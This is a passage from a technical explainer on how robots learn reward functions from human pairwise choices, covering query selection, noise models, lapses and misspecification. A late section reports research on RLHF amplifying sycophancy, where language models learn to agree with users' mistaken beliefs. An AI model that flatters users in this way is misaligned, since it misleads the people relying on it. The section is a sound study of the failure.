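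- Volume removal produced more pairs that participants could not tell apart. The difference was significant for driving and tossing.
- In those two tasks, participants also compared the best trajectory under each learned reward. They significantly preferred the one based on information gain. The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

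The last result matters most, because easy questions are of little use if the robot learns the wrong reward from them. However, this paper's version of volume removal scores queries with probabilities that add up to 1, so it has the problem with identical paths. The experiments therefore don't show how well the 2017 stand-in would have done.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the user's time and patience, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, expressed in bits, from each query's information gain. The robot stops asking questions when the result is negative for every query.

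The simulations gave a query a lower cost if one feature differed much more than the others, since such a query may be easier to interpret. The overall level of the cost was set using 100 simulated users, and the stopping rule was tested on 100 others. In all four tasks, the rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

There is a proposed proof that stopping is optimal exactly when even the best question has a negative score. The reasoning is that questions overlap, so on average earlier answers can only make a given question less informative, and if no question is worth its cost now, none will be later. But this argument covers only questions fixed in advance, whereas a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer.

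For example, suppose four users are equally plausible, two hurried and two careful. One question separates the hurried pair from the careful pair with a 3.1% error rate, which gives 0.80 bits. A second separates the two hurried users almost perfectly but gets random answers from the careful ones, and a third does the reverse, so each of these gives 0.50 bits. If every question carries a penalty of 0.85 bits, the rule stops at once because no single question gains that much. But if the robot asks the first question and then the one that separates the users in the pair indicated by the answer, it gains 1.77 bits on average for a total penalty of 1.70. The rule can therefore stop too early, although here it loses only 0.07 bits on average.

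The 2019 paper's guarantee for greedy information gain has a similar weakness, because it also relies on a property of fixed sets of questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites later work for the claim that no such guarantee is known.

### How the assumed noise affects the choice

The robot uses the likelihood to calculate how uncertain it expects the person to be about their answer, so a wrong β can make it misjudge which questions are worth asking. Suppose the robot can ask one of two questions and considers three users equally plausible. One cares only about speed, one cares only about clearance, and one cares about both equally, with w = (0.7, 0.7).

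| Path A compared with path B | Information gain if β = 1 | Information gain if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s faster, 40 cm closer | 0.58 bits | 0.67 bits |
| 0.05 m/s faster, 10 cm closer | 0.06 bits | 0.84 bits |

The first question has large differences, but the user who cares about both equally has no preference and will answer at random. The second has no exact ties, but its differences are small. A user with β = 10 reliably picks the option they prefer, while a user with β = 1 mostly guesses.

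If the robot assumes β = 10 and the true value is 1, it asks the second question and gets at most 0.06 bits instead of 0.58. It also treats the answer as much stronger evidence than it is. The opposite error loses less information, since a robot that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 10 gets up to 0.67 bits instead of 0.84. This is another reason to guess low when β is unknown. With β = ∞, the robot would consider the 1-centimetre toss-up in the previous table as informative as the easy query.

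When β is uncertain, Bıyık and colleagues suggest computing the information about w for each plausible β and averaging the results.

The link function matters much less. On the matched scale, a Thurstonian robot assigns the easy query 0.76 bits instead of 0.72 and ranks all five queries in that table in the same order. The links can disagree in closer cases. Suppose the robot already knows the weights fairly well and can ask about two paths it expects to be equally good, or about two it expects to be one noise unit apart. Asking about the first pair measures the reward difference Δ more precisely, so the second pair is the better query only if the robot is more uncertain about its Δ. The variance of the second pair's Δ has to be at least 1.9 times that of the first under Bradley-Terry, and at least 1.5 times under Thurstone. If the ratio is between these values, the two robots ask different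 questions, but choosing the wrong one loses at most about a quarter of the information.

### Directing attention to a feature

A question can also ask for the reason behind a choice. Basu and colleagues had a simulated car ask a person which of two trajectories they preferred, and then which feature was most responsible for that preference. With seven driving features and up to 40 queries, the car learned the true weights faster than with choices alone, even when the answers about features were noisy. In a laboratory study, people preferred the driving style learned this way.

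Merker and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, have the robot direct the user's attention instead. As described earlier, their robot makes its prior flat on features that the person neglected in demonstrations, such as the cup's distance from people. This concentrates its uncertainty on those features, so ordinary information gain favours queries whose options differ in them, without a special criterion. In simulation, the largest benefit over the standard method was 30.8%, after four queries in a scene where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and the demonstrations had neglected two features.

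The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the user to focus on it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β and setting β to zero for every feature the user is supposed to ignore. A query then has no information gain if the neglected feature is the same for both paths, however much the paths differ otherwise.

In their user study, each participant answered ten queries per task, with and without these explanations. The explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more when combined with the corrected prior. They also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some said they wanted to balance the features themselves.

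The simulations suggest that this wish was reasonable. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. If the answers concern only distance from people, the robot can't learn how to trade it off against distance from the laptop. The length limit on w makes this worse, because the other weights have to shrink as the weight on the neglected feature grows. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

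### Learning only what changes behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about w, including uncertainty that never affects what the robot does. Suppose one question would reveal 0.72 bits about how far the robot should stay from a dog, and another would reveal 0.47 bits about the laptop. A robot that maximizes information gain will ask about the dog, even if the user doesn't have a dog.

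Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree on the behaviour that matters. For example, f can measure whether they predict the same choices between paths in the user's own home. The robot picks the query after which two weight vectors drawn from the updated posterior would agree best on average. It can compute this from samples of its current belief, without sampling again for every candidate query:

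score = Σ E[P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)]/E[P(q | w)]

The sum is over the two possible answers q, while w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the updated posterior density at w.

The researchers tested the criterion in three settings where the robot learns in one place and works in another.

- In a synthetic problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
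- In a simulated feeding task, the robot learned where to hold a spoon using one model of robot arm and then had to do it with another.
- In a text task, a program learned a simulated reader's idea of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

The new criterion beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry model and gave the right answer about 95% of the time, so there is still no evidence from real people. The designer also needs a representative sample of the situations the robot will face. If the user later gets a dog, for example, the robot will have to ask the questions it skipped.

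An earlier alternative, which Ellis and colleagues also discuss, shows the best trajectory for each of two plausible weight vectors, chosen so that mistaking one for the other would greatly reduce the reward. It finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, but the robot must be able to compute the best trajectory for any weights.

### Choosing pairs for a ranking

Sometimes the goal is just a ranking. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers who grade essays by comparing them in pairs. Each essay has its own score, and the program samples the posterior with Pólya-Gamma variables. Rerunning the sampler for every possible pair and answer would be slow, so the program estimates the effect of each answer with a Gaussian update.

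An October 2026 paper proposes three criteria for choosing the next pair, each based on the predicted effect of one more comparison. The first measures how much the answer would change the ranking, the second how much it would reduce uncertainty about the ranks, and the third how much it would spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty. In tests on synthetic data, a simpler rule based on the entropy of each pair recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate, but the third criterion gave better rankings at the highest noise levels. The best way to choose questions therefore depends on how reliable the answers are, which may be unknown at the start.

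Adaptive questioning can also make the results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning that it inflates the reliability scores examiners traditionally report. Bayes' rule is still valid, and they prove that the posterior converges on the true scores if the program sometimes picks a pair at random.

At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips had little effect on the rankings. But coin flips favour neither essay. A teacher who consistently prefers neat handwriting would bias the ranking towards neatly written essays, and more comparisons by the same teacher would not correct it.

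## When people do not choose as the likelihood assumes

The teacher who favours neat handwriting is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed likelihood and the way people choose. Bayes' rule cannot detect the mismatch, because it only compares candidate weights under the assumed likelihood. With enough answers, the posterior concentrates on the weights that best predict the person's choices, even if none predicts them well.

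### Where the posterior ends up

"Least badly" has an exact meaning. Suppose the person picks A from some query with probability p, while the model with weights w predicts probability q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. It has no upper limit, because q can approach zero for an answer that the person sometimes gives. On average, each answer lowers the log-likelihood of w by the divergence plus a term that is the same for every w. After n answers, the odds between two settings of the weights therefore change by a factor of about e^(n × the difference between their divergences). If the robot asks several different queries, each setting's divergence is the average over them, weighted by how often the robot asks each one.

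Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the point with the smallest divergence. Their theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution, which fits a robot that draws its queries at random. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, discuss a preliminary extension to independent observations from different distributions. Neither result covers a robot that chooses each query based on earlier answers.

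Suppose the three candidate weights are those from the section on updating, which are speed only (1, 0), clearance only (0, 1) and both equally (0.7, 0.7). The user cares only about speed, but answers at random 5% of the time and otherwise chooses as the robot's model assumes, with β = 1 or the matching Gaussian noise. The robot keeps asking the lopsided query, in which path A is 0.8 metres per second faster than path B and 40 centimetres closer to the laptop. Half of the random answers are B, so the user picks B about once in 40 times.

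| Weights | Divergence, Bradley-Terry | Divergence, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 0.085 | 0.222 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| (0, 1) | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Both posteriors settle on (0.7, 0.7), even though the true weights are among the candidates. A user actually picks B 2.5% of the time. With equal weights, the models predict 5% or 6%, which is reasonably close. With the true weights, they predict 0.03% and 0.0001%.

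More data makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. After 40 answers with one mistake, the odds favoring (0.7, 0.7) over the truth are 17 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and 5,200 to 1 under Thurstone. After 80 answers with two mistakes, the odds rise to 300 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and 27 million to 1 under Thurstone.

The outcome also depends on which queries the robot asks. On the milder query, where A is 0.2 metres per second faster and 10 centimetres closer, both models identify the true weights because both already assign it a 12% error rate. If the robot alternates between the two queries, the Bradley-Terry posterior converges to the true weights and the Thurstonian posterior converges to (0.7, 0.7). Switching from logistic to Gaussian noise therefore makes the estimate worse for this fault, because the Gaussian tail is much thinner.

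The error is less severe when the candidates lie on a continuous scale. From the lopsided query alone, the robot would estimate a reward difference of about 3.7 under Bradley-Terry or 3.3 under Thurstone, although the true difference is 8.

The width of the posterior also becomes unreliable. According to the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a correct model with plenty of data gives a roughly Gaussian posterior whose variance matches the sampling variance of its centre. When the model is misspecified, these variances can differ, so a 90% interval may not contain even the closest available weights 90% of the time.

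### Allowing for lapses

Psychologists call a mistake that has nothing to do with the options a lapse. A likelihood can include lapses directly:

P(A chosen) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)·F(Δ)

where F is either link function and ε is the lapse rate, the share of answers that the person gives at random. With ε = 5%, every answer has a probability of at least 2.5% under any weights, so one answer can shift the odds between two settings by a factor of at most 39. In the example with one mistake in 40 answers, the true weights now lead by 3 to 1 under Bradley-Terry and 2.4 to 1 under Thurstone. The lapse rate does much more good than either choice of link, and once it is there the two links nearly agree.

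In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people's error rate doesn't fall to zero however large the reward difference becomes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, includes simulated teachers whose answers it flips with a fixed probability. Flipping 2.5% of answers is equivalent to giving 5% at random, because a random answer is right half the time.

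Choosing the lapse rate ε is harder. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020), which fits a Gaussian link with a lapse rate to judgments of whether a line tilts left or right, warns that lapse rate estimates are notoriously prone to bias. The problem is worse for a reward-learning robot than for a vision scientist, because lapses show up most clearly on questions with an obvious answer, which an efficient robot avoids. Vision researchers sometimes restrict the lapse rate to a fixed range. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) keeps it between 0 and 6%, following a 2001 recommendation by Wichmann and Hill. A robot could use a prior over the same range.

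The lapse rate may not be constant either. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) assumes that attention takes effort and that people attend more closely when more is at stake. When a logistic curve is fitted to data simulated from this model, the lapse rate at the lower end of the curve falls from 21% to 1% as incentives rise. If real users behave this way, they will lapse less on questions about their laptop than on questions about the colour of the robot's status light.

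Besides allowing several peaks in the posterior, a lapse rate treats all unexplained answers as accidents, so it can't correct a consistent habit.

### A curve of the wrong shape

If people could report reward differences as numbers, the exact shape of their errors would matter little. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression that assumes Gaussian errors can still find the right function when the errors are not Gaussian. A robot that learns from choices lacks this protection because it never observes the reward difference. It has to infer the difference from an assumed curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities, so an error in the curve causes an error in the inferred reward.

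Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, measured how much performance suffers when the assumed link is wrong, using two simulated robots, a running HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. A program answered the queries, first with a logistic link and then with a linear one, in which the choice probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. Three of the five learning methods assumed a logistic link in both cases. The table gives the average reward of the final policies over 50 runs.

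| Method | Link it assumes | HalfCheetah, logistic answers | HalfCheetah, linear answers | Hopper, logistic answers | Hopper, linear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | Logistic | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Logistic | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | None | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
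| Sign-SZPO | None | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Zhang and Ying attribute the losses in the first three rows to the mismatch. The mismatch can't be the only cause, because the evolution strategy assumes no link and had the largest drop on the Hopper. Changing the curve also changes how noisy the answers are, which can make the task harder for every method. The fairest comparison is between ZPG and Sign-SZPO, which work in similar ways. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the link it assumes was right, and much worse on both robots when that link was wrong.

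Even so, the experiment is of little help in choosing between logistic and Gaussian noise. A linear link with the same slope at zero as the logistic curve reaches 100% where the logistic curve is at 88%, and this gap is far larger than the one between the logistic and Gaussian curves.

Sign-SZPO avoids the link by asking for less information. It repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
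2. Run the old and the new policy and ask which run was better, several times if possible.
3. Take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the direction of the change if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

Sign-SZPO works for any symmetric link that rises with the reward difference, given some smoothness conditions. ZPG inverts the logistic curve to estimate how much better one policy is. If that curve is wrong, ZPG still moves in the right direction, but its steps are the wrong size. Sign-SZPO is more robust, but it learns a policy without a reward function or a posterior, and it needs new comparisons at every step, so it suits a simulator better than a real kitchen.

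Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the link as another unknown. For each candidate policy, one of his methods computes the reward differences that the policy implies and finds the increasing curve that best maps those differences to the observed choices. It then selects the policy whose curve fits best.

Even with a free curve, the comparisons determine reward differences up to a constant multiple, provided there are at least three options and the comparisons are varied enough. The difference between A and C has to equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and the only increasing transformation that preserves all such sums is multiplication by a constant. Kallus needs the rewards only up to scale, because he separately sets how far the new policy may drift from the original.

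Even a thousand answers may not be enough to distinguish a logistic link function from a Gaussian one, so ten cannot determine the function's whole shape. For a household robot, a lapse rate is therefore a more realistic safeguard than a link function estimated from the data. Replacing logistic noise with Gaussian noise helps only if the person's noise is closer to Gaussian, and even then only slightly.

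### Four responses and a reversed sign

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a more worrying failure, in which language models learn from human preferences to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. If the link is correct, whether the learned reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. When this average is positive, agreeing responses get a higher average reward.

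They then construct four responses for which this fails. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The language model produces them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. People choose as follows:

| Comparison | First response chosen | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% | 43% |
| a or c | 41.4% | 40% |
| a or d | 12.6% | 50% |
| b or c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b or d | 98.0% | 58% |
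| c or d | 5.6% | 60% |

In pairs where only one response agrees, the log-odds of choosing that response average 0.316. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 lower than the others. This fit assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons would not change the result.

The preferences in the table are circular. People prefer b to d, d to c and c to b, so no reward function could produce these choices. "The wrong sign" therefore means that two ways of summarizing contradictory choices disagree, not that the model reversed a true reward. The positive average comes mostly from one very lopsided comparison, b against d. If we average the choice probabilities instead, correcting responses win 52% of the time, which agrees with the Bradley-Terry result.

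A Thurstonian fit doesn't help, because it gives agreeing responses a disadvantage of about 0.04 even though the corresponding average of Φ⁻¹(P) is about +0.12. The poor fit is at least easy to spot, since the model gives b a 58% chance of winning a comparison that b actually wins 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the signs must agree if the average log-odds is large enough relative to the model's average error on the mixed pairs.

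They then measure the problem in public reward models, using questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Part of the gap may reflect style, because the researchers instructed the language model differently for the two kinds of response. If the gap does come from people who like being agreed with, a different noise curve would not fix it, because the model would be accurately learning preferences that are a poor guide to the truth.

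### What people judge in a short clip

The reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards at each step. When people compare short clips, that sum leaves out where each clip ends. Suppose a robot bringing coffee gets a reward of −1 for each step until the coffee arrives, and it starts five steps from the user. In one clip it takes two steps towards the user, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so both standard likelihoods predict a 50–50 split, but almost anyone would pick the first because it ends closer to the user.

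Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With this difference, the logistic curve gives a 98% chance that the first clip is chosen. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a speeding car about to hit a brick wall, and the other shows it escaping with a scrape. The summed reward is higher for the clip with the wall because it ends before the crash.

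Knox and colleagues collected choices from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned by assuming regret also led to policies that matched people's preferences more closely. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Summed reward lacks this guarantee in several cases, including when clips are a single step long.

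If people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the wrong quantity. Regret is the sum, over all steps, of how far each action falls short of the best one. The negative of the shortfall at each step is called the optimal advantage, and the robot will mistake it for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. The optimal advantage depends on the surroundings as well as on what the person wants, so if someone moves the laptop, the best route and the advantages change even though the user's wishes stay the same.

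The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A robot that uses the regret model and knows the grid doesn't wrap around will conclude that the person likes the left edge.

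Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which is the reward during the clip plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow. The robot learns this estimate along with the reward, so a person's mistaken belief can affect the estimate without distorting the learned reward. The table shows which learning assumptions let the robot recover the person's goals if it has unlimited choices to learn from and knows how its environment works.

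| What the person judges | Robot assumes summed reward | Robot assumes regret | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares, with two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The robot recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot to learn 25 rewards and 25 estimates of the future. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the test can't show that real people do.

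An easier solution is to show clips that end in the same state, so that the estimates of the future cancel. In the simulation, this made learning faster. Knox and colleagues also note that regret and summed reward give identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and have predictable effects. A coffee robot therefore avoids the problem by showing two complete deliveries from the same starting point. If it shows two-second excerpts instead, the problem remains, and switching to Gaussian noise would not fix it, because the error is in Δ, not in the curve that converts it to a probability.

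### Reliability that varies

Both standard likelihoods use one noise level for every question and every person. Liu, Shi and Sun review methods that give each person their own β, but point out that one value per person can still be inadequate, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others. Some newer methods let β depend on the type of question or on a person's background.

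If carelessness follows a pattern, it biases the weights. Take a user who cares equally about speed and clearance but is four times as precise on questions about clearance, perhaps because a picture of a cup near a laptop is easier to judge than a speed. Under either link, this user's choices look the same as those of someone who cares four times as much about clearance as about speed, an instance of the general confounding of β and scale.

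Random variation is less harmful, though the choice of link matters somewhat. If a person's noise is Gaussian but its size varies unpredictably from question to question, their average choice curve has fatter tails than Φ. One particular pattern of variation produces the logistic curve exactly. Bradley-Terry is therefore safer for a user whose attention varies. Thurstone's general formula can do better if the amount of noise depends on the options, but the robot would have to learn each option's noise level.

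Response times could supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to learn how strong each preference is. Its control experiment shuffles the times across the dataset and leaves the choices unchanged. If a method then does worse, it must have been using real information in the timing. However, people could also answer slowly because they were interrupted.

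### Similar options

With three or more options, Luce's formula counts near-duplicates separately, which is how a second copy of the long way round took probability from the straight path. Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction for robotics in 2020, the LESS model, whose name stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each option's strength by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

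P(i chosen) is proportional to e^(βR_i) / (sum of s(i, k) over all options k)

Here s(i, k) is the similarity of two options' features, from 0 for unrelated options to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the straight path and two copies of the long way all have the same reward. The straight path's strength is divided by 1 and each copy's by 2, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%.

The correction matters most for demonstrations, where a person in effect chooses one path from a huge number of similar ones. In a pairwise query, if the two paths shown are the only options counted, the divisors are 1 + s(A, B) for A and 1 + s(B, A) for B. These are equal, so they cancel and LESS reduces to Bradley-Terry.

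Similarity can still make two paths easier to compare, and switching to Gaussian noise captures this only if the robot also models correlated noise.

### Preferences that go in circles

A person can apply the same rule to every choice and still have circular preferences. For example, a user who picks the faster of two robot paths unless the other has at least 0.3 more clearance can prefer path A to B, B to C, and C to A.

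| | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Path B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Path C | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The user picks A over B and B over C, because the differences in clearance are only 0.2. But C has 0.4 more clearance than A, so the user picks C over A.

If the robot asks all three questions equally often, both likelihoods fit best when the two weights are equal, and they then predict a 50% chance for every choice. As the answers accumulate, the robot becomes certain that either a unit of speed is worth exactly a unit of clearance or the user answers at random. Repeating a question would expose the error, because the user always gives the same answer to the same question. If the robot asks each question only once, the answers look like noise.

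The logistic and Gaussian curves fail in the same way here because both need a single reward for each path. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that drop this requirement and directly use the probability that one response beats another. These methods can represent circular preferences, for example by scoring a policy on how often its responses beat those of a reference policy. But there isn't always a winner. In this example, each path beats one of the others and loses to the third.

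How much this matters for robots depends on how often people use rules like this one. In Bradley's long experience with food tests, a single score per item usually fitted well, which is mildly reassuring. But a taster may form one overall impression of a sample, while someone comparing two robot paths can easily look at speed first and clearance second.

### Answers from several people

Pooling answers can produce a misleading reward even when each person follows the model perfectly. Suppose three people, each with β = 1, share a robot and answer its questions equally often. Two of them prefer path A by 1.5, and the third prefers path B by 4. Summed over the three people, B's reward is 1 higher than A's.

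The first two pick A 82% of the time and the third picks it 2% of the time, so the household picks A 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry robot infers that A is better by 0.2. With Gaussian noise on the matched scale, the household picks A 54% of the time, and the robot again infers that A is better. Because a choice probability must lie between 0% and 100%, a strong preference affects the pooled choices less than its size would suggest.

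It is debatable whether the robot should add up rewards at all. The third person may just be more decisive than the others, and the robot can't tell from their answers whether they also have more to lose. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the choice of target as the central question. The options they list are an average reward, a reward for each subgroup, a personal reward, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. Choosing a link function doesn't settle which of these the robot should learn.

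The robot can record who gave each answer and learn separate weights for each person, perhaps with a shared prior so that one person's answers still help estimate the others' weights. In the example, it would then learn that two people mildly prefer the fast path and that one, probably the owner of the laptop, strongly objects.
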